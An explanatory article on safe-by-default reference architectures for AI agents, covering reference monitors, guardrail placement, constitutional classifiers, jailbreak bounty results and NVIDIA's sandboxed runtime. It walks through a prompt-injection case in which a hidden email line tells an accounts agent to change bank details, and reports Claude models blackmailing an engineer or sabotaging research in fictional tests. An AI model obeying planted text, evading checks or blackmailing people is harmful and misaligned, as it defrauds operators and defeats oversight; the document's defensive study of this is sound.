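# Safe-by-default reference architectures for AI systems: guardrails, audited controls and adoption

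## What a safe-by-default reference architecture contains

A reference architecture is a reusable design for a whole class of systems. It specifies which parts such a system needs, what each part does and how they connect, but not whose products to use. Software engineers have long used reference architectures for systems such as insurance software and military networks. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also been drawing them up for AI systems, with growing attention to agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can send a message, edit a record or move money as well as answer a question. A reader may catch a mistake in an answer before it does any harm, but by the time someone notices a mistaken payment, the money has already left the account.

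An architecture is safe by default if its protective settings are on when the system arrives and someone has to act to weaken them. This is usually the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the AI system and sets its permissions.

### Architecture, product, checklist and law

The US Department of Defense (DoD) wrote its own definition of "reference architecture" because the term had so many meanings. DoD's *Reference Architecture Description* (2010) defines it as an authoritative source that "guides and constrains the instantiations of multiple architectures and solutions". A reference architecture has five elements: a stated purpose, principles that should seldom change, technical positions (the standards to follow, which the department expected to change often), patterns that show how parts fit together, and a shared vocabulary. A team building for one site replaces the abstract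 parts with real equipment and software.

That replacement introduces products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an architecture for "zero trust", the premise that a system never grants trust implicitly and must keep re-evaluating it. In the project behind *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), NIST and its collaborators built working implementations of that one architecture using commercially available technology.

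A checklist is weaker than an architecture because it names controls without specifying how they connect. An organisation can implement every control on the list and still leave a path that bypasses them all. Anderson (1972) made a related criticism in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, arguing that an earlier government task force's criteria for secure hardware and software were necessary but not sufficient, and may have done harm for that reason.

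Laws set requirements but mostly leave the design to others. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires products with digital elements to have "a secure by default configuration" unless the manufacturer and a business customer have agreed otherwise. This requirement is in the Act's first annex, which Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces. It does not specify which component should refuse which request.

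"Safe by default" adapts the security phrase "secure by default". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerable by design*, joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in about a dozen other countries, describes secure-by-default products as ones that resist common attacks "out of the box without added charge". The guidance compares these protections to seatbelts in new cars. Under the guidance, products should also make customers acutely aware that they raise their own risk when they leave the safe settings. An October 2023 update applies the guidance to AI software and models. "Safe" is wider than "secure", though, because an agent can pay the wrong supplier by misreading an order, with no attacker involved.

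### The parts of an agent

The harness is the software around an agent's model. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, assigns the harness everything except the model's reasoning: running tools, keeping memory and managing the text the model receives. The harness runs inside a runtime, the environment that can isolate the agent's processes and limit which files, networks and credentials they reach. One supplier can provide both, but NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* separates them because the harness guides what an agent tries to do, while the runtime determines what it can do.

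A guardrail is a check at run time that allows, blocks, changes or escalates an input, an output or an action. Some guardrails are AI models that estimate whether text is harmful, and others are fixed rules. Policy means the machine-readable rules on which actions an agent may take. An enforcement point is where the system lets a request through or stops it under those rules. NIST's *Glossary* separates the component that makes the decision from the component that enforces it. This matters because a correct decision gives no protection if the request can reach its target by a route without an enforcement point.

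### Principles from older computer security

The Air Force already had that last worry in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards, locks and protected communication lines could keep outsiders away, but they could not stop someone with a legitimate account from writing a program to take control of the operating system. Anderson and the study's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of authorised uses. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write", in each cell.

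The mechanism must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter its own checker is in effect unchecked. It must always be invoked; any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

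The panel applied the conditions to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not serve as the reference monitor either. With its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had broken into it, so it was not tamperproof. Nobody can completely analyse a large language model's billions of parameters either, so however well the model behaves, it cannot be a reference monitor in the 1972 sense.

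Anderson also concluded that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit if its designers did not build security in from the start. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, however, think existing products can become secure over several iterations. The disagreement matters for agents because many operators are connecting new models to older payment and record systems.

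The other main source is a set of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Huang (2026) calls them the bedrock of security engineering in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, an article for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, and translates several of them into parts of an agent. Four are most relevant to safe defaults.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies any action unless a rule permits it. This makes omissions in the rules easier to notice. If someone leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted actions, users are blocked and soon complain, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions can go unnoticed for years because everything appears to work.

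Complete mediation means checking every access, every time, with no way around the check. It makes earlier approvals suspect, because a supplier who was genuine last month may have a hijacked mailbox today. In Huang's version, every call to the model passes through a gateway and every use of a tool passes through a broker.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. Huang's example is a token, a kind of digital ticket, that lets an agent read only customer record 12345, for one named task, and expires after 60 seconds.

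Open design is the rule that protection must not depend on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. The only secrets should be keys and passwords, which the owner can change. Outsiders can then examine and judge the mechanism. The rule suits a fixed payment limit better than it suits a guardrail that is itself an AI model, because an attacker with a copy of that model can try one wording after another until one passes.

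### An accounts agent and a planted instruction

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read suppliers' emails, check each invoice against the purchase order and pay the ones that match. An email arrives with an invoice for €18,400 that exactly matches an open order. Below the signature, in white type on a white background, a line says that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant must update the account number before paying. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads and intended to act as an instruction to it. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

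In an attack with no checks in place, the harness fetches the email through its mail tool and puts the text into the model's context alongside the operator's instructions. The model processes all of it as text and produces two tool calls, one to change the supplier's account number and one to pay the invoice. The harness passes both on. The runtime opens the connection to the payment service because paying invoices is the agent's job. The payment service finds a valid credential and sends the money. The log records the transfer to the thief's account as a routine payment, with the right amount and a matching order.

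A designer could put a check at any of these places, and each has its own way of failing.

| Place | A check that could sit there | How the attack could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | A guardrail that looks for instructions aimed at an AI system | The attacker finds a wording that it does not recognise |
| Model | Training to rank the operator's instructions above text from third parties | The model takes the planted line for a legitimate request |
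| Harness | A pause for human approval before any change of bank details | The approver clicks through the fortieth request of the day |
| Runtime | A policy that gives the agent no route to supplier records | The operator opens the route, because suppliers do change banks |
| Payment service | A hold on payments to a new account until someone phones the supplier | The employee dials the number printed in the email |
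| Log | A record of the email, the tool calls, each decision and the payment | The money has gone before anyone reads the record |

The checks on the email and in the model evaluate language, so they are what the Frontier Model Forum calls probabilistic and can go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. A runtime policy is deterministic, so the same request under the same rules gets the same answer, whatever the email contained. It also limits the damage when an earlier check fails. The same planted text may do little harm in a tightly isolated agent with narrow permissions but a lot in one with stored credentials and wide access to files.

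A deterministic rule is only as good as the permissions people write into it. If the operator has authorised the accounts agent to edit supplier records, even a flawless reference monitor will let it change a supplier's bank details and send a payment to a thief. Huang proposes tying permission to purpose. When a task begins, the system issues a token that records the goal, the resources the agent may access, the expected kinds of action, a budget and an expiry time, and later checks refuse anything outside those bounds. A token for "pay this invoice" would not cover a change of bank details. However, a classification model has to turn the user's plain-language goal into those bounds, so the deterministic checks still depend on a probabilistic component.

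The accounts agent is hard to secure because its job requires it to see supplier records, read emails from strangers and send instructions to a payment service. The Frontier Model Forum repeats a warning from the programmer Simon Willison about this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any of the three would help but make the agent less useful. For instance, the company could restrict the agent to mail from known suppliers, which would stop a stranger but not a thief who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox.

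In a safe-by-default version, the agent could not edit supplier records unless an operator switched that feature on. When switching it on, the operator would see what the change exposes.

### The early designs for foundation-model systems

Software engineers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, produced the early reference architectures for this kind of system. In *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (2024, first posted in 2023), Lu, Zhu and colleagues described a design for systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The design has a layer for the running system, a layer of monitoring tools, and a supply-chain layer that produces the components. Designers can let the model answer directly, which takes fewer resources, or have a human or automated verifier check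 the answer before the user sees it, which suits cases where errors would have serious consequences. Lu, Zhu and colleagues considered it essential to record the inputs and outputs of models, guardrails and external tools, because the system's owner, the model's provider and several suppliers may share responsibility for a decision.

*Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a companion design for agents, based on a review of 57 studies, that is more specific about where guardrails go. It places them on user inputs, model outputs, retrieved documents, calls to external tools and the intermediate steps of a plan. In the accounts example, a retrieval guardrail might inspect the email and an execution guardrail might inspect the payment call. A "black box recorder" keeps the inputs and outputs of every component, including the guardrails, with the time and location,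 for example in a log that nobody can alter.

The design already uses most of today's vocabulary, but it does not insist on its controls as the 1972 conditions did. Lu and colleagues call the guardrails and recorder "plugins", which suggests that a builder may leave them out. A reference monitor that is optional fails the second condition. The evaluation was also light. Lu and colleagues showed that the design could describe real systems by mapping its components onto two existing agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, but they did not measure whether a guardrail in any of the five positions stopped an attack.

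The follow-up, *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), describes 18 architectural patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. Guardrails are one of the patterns. Most of the others concern how agents form goals, make plans, review them and cooperate, which fairly reflects what builders were working on at the time.

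In this early work, Lu and colleagues expected foundation models to gradually absorb most of the components around them, both in the running system and in the layer that monitors it, perhaps leaving a single very large model and little else. They saw this chiefly as a maintenance problem and recommended small, separable components connected by adapters. The problem is bigger for safety, and it affects where checks should go, because once the model has absorbed a check, an auditor can no longer remove it and test it on its own.

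### Where opinions divide

Few security engineers would dispute least privilege, but they disagree about where the controls belong. The Frontier Model Forum favours controls at every layer, with responsibility shared among developers, deployers, tool providers and users. NVIDIA's engineers also want controls both inside and outside the agent, but regard only the outside ones as authoritative. The choice depends largely on how far to rely on a usually correct check for actions that are hard to undo, like the €18,400 payment.

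There is just as much disagreement about how to prove that a control works. Anderson and the panel had little faith in "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. Every known team had succeeded, and even a failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. The panel wanted a proof that the model of the system was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched it. A short payment rule might meet that standard, but a guardrail that runs on a language model cannot, so its defenders have to rely on its miss rate (the share of harmful cases it lets through) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it blocks). Those rates depend heavily on who chose the test cases, which is one reason to demand outside audits.

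Even an effective control protects only the people who use it. Computer makers in 1972 had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic in the commercial market, where most of their customers were. CISA and its partners now ask manufacturers to voluntarily take the burden of security off customers, and the European Union has written secure defaults into law. Others hope that free, open standards will spread further and faster than legislation. With any of these approaches, an operator who finds the approval step a nuisance may still be able to switch it off.

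## The case for safeguards in and around the model

A chatbot's recipes for bread and for a nerve agent go through the same channel, in the same format, to users with the same permissions, so a permission rule can't distinguish them. A list of banned words does a little better, but it also blocks toxicology students who name a poison, and poisoners can get past it by avoiding the name. The recipes differ only in meaning, which is the main argument for starting with the model's own training and with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless".

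Some recent evidence fits this argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons, the small computing units inside a model, to detect harmful text. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The neurons generally beat keyword search without extra training, and classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

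The same reasoning applies to agents. Honest suppliers change banks, so both genuine and fraudulent emails contain requests to update an account number. A fixed rule can either hold every such request, which means phoning every supplier, or let them all through. A classifier that reads the whole email can use more evidence, such as whether the request is addressed to an AI assistant rather than the accounts department. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees. It says deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, so developers may add classifiers.

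Nobody can write a rule for every situation, but training can influence what a model does in situations that no rule covers. The effects of training also carry over to every product that operators build on the model, so an operator who installs no safeguards still gets some protection. This is close to what "safe by default" means. The provider's classifiers can protect operators in the same way, as long as the provider runs them on the interface that the operator uses.

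Supporters do not expect any single check to be perfect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats classifiers as imperfect layers around a trained model. How often such layers fail together is a separate question.

### One request, step by step

If an employee tells the accounts agent to "Pay the invoices that arrived this week", an input check scores the message against the company's policy and lets it through. The same check might well have stopped a request to pay an invoice into the employee's own account.

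Next, the harness fetches the emails, and a retrieval check scores each one before its text reaches the model. An operator who checks only what users type would miss the planted line about new bank details, because it came in an email. If the check flags an email, the harness can leave it out, cut the suspicious passage or mark it. The Frontier Model Forum mentions techniques that alter outside text so that the model can more easily tell it apart from trusted instructions.

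The model then generates its tool calls. If its training works as intended, it ignores the planted line. If the training fails, an output check still examines the proposed calls, ideally alongside the employee's request, since an instruction to "pay the invoices" gives no reason to change anyone's bank details.

The designer also has to decide how the system should respond to a flag. Refusal stops the task, and it is the easiest response to build but the most irritating when the flag is wrong. Rewriting keeps the useful part of the task, so the agent might still pay the invoice, but into the account already on file. Escalation sends the case to a person or to a slower, more accurate classifier.

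People expect a chatbot's words to appear as it writes them, so the output check cannot wait for the finished answer. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the surrounding software must cut the answer off as soon as the estimate crosses a limit. One tester seemed to have beaten the whole system, but the team found that a programming error had released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Tool calls are easier to handle because the harness can hold a call, such as a payment order, until the check is complete.

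*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes two releases from 2023 that supplied early versions of these parts. Meta's Llama Guard is a classifier that assigns prompts and answers to fixed categories, such as self-harm or hate speech, and flags violations. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a framework for arranging such checks. Developers use its language, Colang, to specify how conversations may proceed, where to send particular topics and which validators to run, such as a filter for personal information.

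Ramnauth and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. Fixed categories and a finite set of labelled examples leave gaps, especially for subtle harm and for material in several languages. Frameworks also tend to check one input or output at a time, but some harm builds up slowly. A mental-health assistant might give an acceptable reply at every turn and still miss signs of risk that accumulate over the conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues therefore use a second model to monitor the whole interaction and filter, regenerate or redirect replies, but do not claim a formal guarantee for it.

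### Training a classifier from a written policy

Labelling thousands of examples by hand is slow, and a policy change means redoing much of it. Sharma and colleagues instead start from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that lists both forbidden and permitted content. Their chemical-weapons version forbids buying or purifying restricted chemicals but permits explaining household chemicals or school chemistry.

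A language model without refusal training then writes questions for every category, along with answers to them. Each example starts from a category, so its label is already known. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It adds machine-written attacks and a large pool of ordinary, harmless text, then trains a language model on the whole collection to predict each example's label. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

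A classifier that has seen only dangerous chemistry may learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found that spelling out permitted content in the constitution was essential for limiting wrongful refusals. Even so, their classifiers added noticeably more false alarms on chemistry questions than on everyday traffic, so the false alarms mostly affected chemists, students and other people with good reasons to ask.

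### Thresholds and rare attacks

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false alarm rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

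Even half a percentage point in the false-positive rate can matter a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. Although the classifier is fairly accurate, harmless requests so outnumber attacks that it produces 9,999 false alerts and 95 true ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is a real attack.

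If a person spends two minutes on each alert, the review takes about 336 hours. If the system instead refuses every flagged request automatically, almost ten thousand legitimate requests fail. A false alarm rate of 0.05% with the same catch rate would produce about 500 false alerts. Roughly one alert in six would then be real, and the review would take about 20 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Five attacks still get through in each case because the catch rate is unchanged.

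A cascade of two checks can limit false alarms without using too much computation. The first check uses little computation and flags content liberally, and a second, more accurate and computationally intensive check examines only what the first flagged. The first check can be oversensitive because a mistaken flag adds some computing time rather than blocking a user's answer. OpenAI uses this method for subjects such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content for a slower model to review.

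### What the attack tests found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs paid programmes for finding security flaws. An estimated 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. The team set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, the testers submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions.

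The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. As of 2025, however, human testers had tried to break the prototype but not this later version.

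Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first attacked the older design again and found that its output classifier, which read answers without the questions, passed some harmful answers that looked innocent on their own. Their replacement reads the question and answer together. It took 50% more compute to run, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it.

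In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing. The probe adds almost no computation. It tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining their scores catches more attacks than either does alone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

In each round, testers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it drew out at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

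| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

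The cost column compares the classifiers with one another, so the final system's 3.5% is not an increase in the cost of running the model. The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate, 0.05%, with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement by that comparison is smaller. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

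One successful attack is also too little evidence for a reliable comparison. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The guarded models also differed between rounds, and the team changed the questions and rewards along the way.

The search for universal jailbreaks gives better evidence of progress. Against the older design, testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, a paid programme can miss attacks that others find. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

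Testers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to each one, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust. They argue that a defence can still make attacks slow, expensive and less rewarding. Evading the classifiers often damages the model's answers. Two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The researchers worry about the gap between those two results because it suggests that attackers can find methods that damage the answers less.

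Sharma and colleagues add that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs many good answers. In their simplified model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step would have about a 0.6% chance of getting one at all ten steps. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which understates the attacker's chances, since a method that works on one question will often work on the next.

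The reply is much weaker for the accounts agent. A thief who plants an instruction in an email needs only one payment, not ten good answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot on preset questions and did not cover other kinds of deployment, so their results do not give a miss rate for planted instructions. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone for agents while research on prompt injection is still maturing.

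### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier is not given the policy behind its training examples and has to infer the rules from what they have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead take a written policy and a piece of text, reason about how the policy applies to the text, and return a verdict with the reasoning. The operator can change the policy by editing a document. The accounts company could write a rule that suppliers may announce new bank details but may not address instructions to an AI system, and start using it the same afternoon.

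This makes the approach attractive for a reference architecture, which has to suit many operators with different rules. But it takes more computing time. OpenAI has a similar internal tool, and in some product launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than this approach, so OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks.

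OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The larger open model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for the internal tool and 32.5% for the larger model's untuned parent. This scoring is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right only about 48% of the time if its errors were independent. The score also does not separate misses from false alarms, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how many alerts to expect.

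An auditor would do better to test the model's verdicts on fresh examples than to accept its written reasoning. The reasoning appears to show how the model reached a verdict, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, even language that does not reflect the policy in question.

A guardrail that is a language model also has to process the attacker's text. In one test, OpenAI measured whether a user's message could make its safeguard models break an instruction from the system's owner. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, a use it does not recommend for these models, so the numbers are not miss rates for classification. But they suggest that an operator should test whether a planted instruction can sway the guardrail as well as the agent.

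### How far training carries over

Safety training alone did little to stop the people who attacked Anthropic's 2025 prototype. On a sample of their prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that about 16% of attacks succeeded against a model without safety training and about 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The testers had disguised many of their questions as harmless ones, which made refusal training less useful and also kept the success rate low for the model without safety training.

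For agents, the bigger difficulty is that training may not carry over from chat to action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research in fictional tests when doing so served their assigned goal, and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but did not prepare the models to act as agents.

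Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in dilemmas similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning for the choice, it fell to about 3%.

Another set of training examples looked much less like the tests: a user faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave advice without using tools. Training on these examples matched the best result from the direct approach with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. Training directly on test-like dilemmas had lowered the test score without improving results on separate audits. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A good test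 score may therefore mean little if the developer has trained the model on something close to the test.

So some kinds of training can carry over to situations very unlike those in the training, but developers have to find out which. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they say their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in other scenarios. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

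Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge has a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap examined several methods and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a serious limitation for an open-weight model, because people who download it can work on the model directly, without the provider's input and output checks.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring its written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey's team wants to develop monitors that inspect the model's internal activations, as the linear probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers already does for weapons questions. Such monitors need access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a model through a provider's interface usually lack.

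## The case for enforcing limits outside the agent

A company that rents its model still decides which systems the agent can log in to, which network addresses it can reach and which payments the payment service accepts. Supporters of outside enforcement say those decisions should be final. They argue that training, prompts and classifiers only change how likely a model is to do something, so any limit that must always hold should be enforced in an environment the agent cannot alter.

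Small probabilities add up when an agent performs many tasks. Suppose training and guardrails have reduced harmful tool calls to one per 1,000 tasks. If failures are independent, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day has about a 63% chance of making at least one such call each day. A payment service that refuses transfers to unknown accounts will block every such transfer, however many times the agent tries.

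Better models do not remove the problem. NVIDIA points out that the skills an agent uses to solve problems creatively also help it find routes its instructions do not cover, as agents at several organisations did in the summer of 2026.

The argument for enforcing limits outside the agent holds even if the model is not hostile. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares AI models to insider risks, the security term for people who could do damage with access they legitimately hold. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions*). Microsoft therefore surrounds its models with deterministic controls.

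### Behavioural and infrastructure controls

In March 2026 NVIDIA argued that agents need safety, capability and autonomy, and that existing approaches reliably delivered only two. An accounts agent with no access to the payment service is safe and autonomous, but it cannot do its job. If it stops for approval at every step, it is safe and capable, but an employee has to supervise it constantly. With full access and no supervision, it is capable and autonomous, but it has to police itself, using guardrails that run in the same process they are supposed to guard. NVIDIA was launching its own alternative, so this was partly a sales pitch, but Anderson's panel had the same worry about self-policing in 1972.

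NVIDIA's August 2026 account of the agent stack classifies prompts, model safeguards and the harness's logic as behavioural controls, which steer the agent. Identity, permissions and isolation are infrastructure controls, and the agent cannot choose whether to comply with them.

NVIDIA considers the harness a particularly bad place to enforce a guarantee. Some harnesses let developers replace core behaviour with plugins, so they cannot reliably protect their own checks from modification. Safety logic in a harness also relies on assumptions about model behaviour that go out of date as models improve.

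If the secure runtime is just a tool the agent may call, the agent can decline to call it. NVIDIA therefore wants the runtime to exist before the agent does, and the harness, its plugins and its tools to start inside it. A subagent, which is a helper that an agent starts for part of a task, gets its own runtime with limits it cannot exceed.

NVIDIA sums up the approach in five design rules:

- **Above proposes, below decides.** The model, harness, tools and memory sit above a boundary and can only make requests. None of them can grant itself authority.
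- **The authoritative policy sits below the boundary.** A copy in the prompt may help the agent plan, but it is only advice.
- **Check every effect.** This covers files, processes, network requests, data operations, messages and physical devices, and is complete mediation under a newer name.
- **Give access just in time.** Credentials should be narrow, short-lived and easy to withdraw.
- **Isolate and recover.** Operators should be able to cut off one agent quickly, repair the damage and keep the record.

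Classifiers are still useful under these rules. NVIDIA lets risk signals reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. If a classifier finds the supplier's email suspicious, the runtime could suspend the agent's permission to pay until an employee reviews the email, so a false alarm causes a delay. If the classifier misses the attack, the agent still has only its ordinary permissions, and the company is no worse off than it would have been without the classifier.

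Not every agent needs the same restrictions, so NVIDIA defines four security profiles.

| Profile | Typical work | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Writing code with disposable data | No credentials for live systems, restricted network, recorded sessions |
| Connected | Pre-release work with approved services | Short-lived identity, masked data, limits on rate and spending, full logs |
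| Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access for one task, independent checks, human approval for high-impact actions |
| Adversarial | Runs with frontier models or without guardrails, and simulated attacks | No communication unless a rule permits it, automatic quarantine, strongest isolation |

The accounts agent changes live data, so it needs at least the production profile. The company decides whether an €18,400 payment counts as "high-impact". NVIDIA adds that an agent running simulated attacks should rarely touch live systems, and when it does, it should have narrower access than an ordinary production agent.

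### The parts of the Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA turned these ideas into a reference design, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it announced on 28 September 2026. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the platform as a combination of OpenShell, an open-source runtime, and Sentry, an optional watchdog on separate hardware. Most of what follows is NVIDIA's description of its own product.

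The main page for NVIDIA's *OpenShell* lists four parts, the first of which is the sandbox where the agent runs. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files and devices, enforces the sandbox's limits, so they still apply when the agent writes and runs new code. The agent cannot open files outside the allowed folders or run as the system administrator. Changing those limits requires destroying the sandbox and making a new one, but an operator can change network rules while the agent runs.

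As of May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, a sandbox would by default log a warning and start anyway if its kernel could not apply the file limits. Operators had to choose a stricter setting to prevent this. NVIDIA calls the default appropriate for most deployments because a folder on the list may not exist on every machine. That is a good reason to skip a missing folder, but a weaker one for running with no file isolation. The default also seems hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's August requirement that a missing control should put the system into a safer state.

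The supervisor launches the agent as a restricted process and checks each outgoing request against policy. If the operator has configured it to inspect the traffic to a service, it can let the agent read from that service while blocking changes through the same interface.

As of June 2026, NVIDIA's supervisor was "outside the agent" only in the sense that it ran outside the agent's process. It ran inside each sandbox, not on a separate machine. Red Hat (2026), an NVIDIA partner, found in its own test that OpenShell blocked a data leak but not an attack on a kernel flaw. A virtual machine contained that attack.

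The supervisor also keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder, and the supervisor substitutes the real credential only for requests that pass its checks and go to an endpoint that NVIDIA's documentation calls "profile-authorized". If a planted instruction causes the accounts agent to email its payment key to a thief, the thief receives only the useless placeholder. However, the agent can still misuse the key through permitted requests.

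The gateway manages many sandboxes from one place, storing their policies, delivering credentials and allowing separate permissions for teams that share machines. If a supervisor cannot fetch an update, it continues with the last working configuration. This keeps agents running through an outage, but it could also delay an order to withdraw access. The remaining part, the policy prover, checks the policy before an operator relies on it.

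An attacker who takes control of the server's operating system might be able to disable the supervisor. NVIDIA's Sentry, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as an independent watchdog, is meant to address this risk by running on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, separate from the processor that runs the agent. According to the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's launch post, these units sit on the only path to the model in one of the company's large systems. A watchdog in that position could stop an agent from planning further steps by cutting it off from its model.

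NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. That would stop a long series of harmful actions, but it would not reverse a payment order already sent. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026), NVIDIA also says that the platform could have prevented a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That claim would be convincing if an outside team replayed the attack and the platform stopped it.

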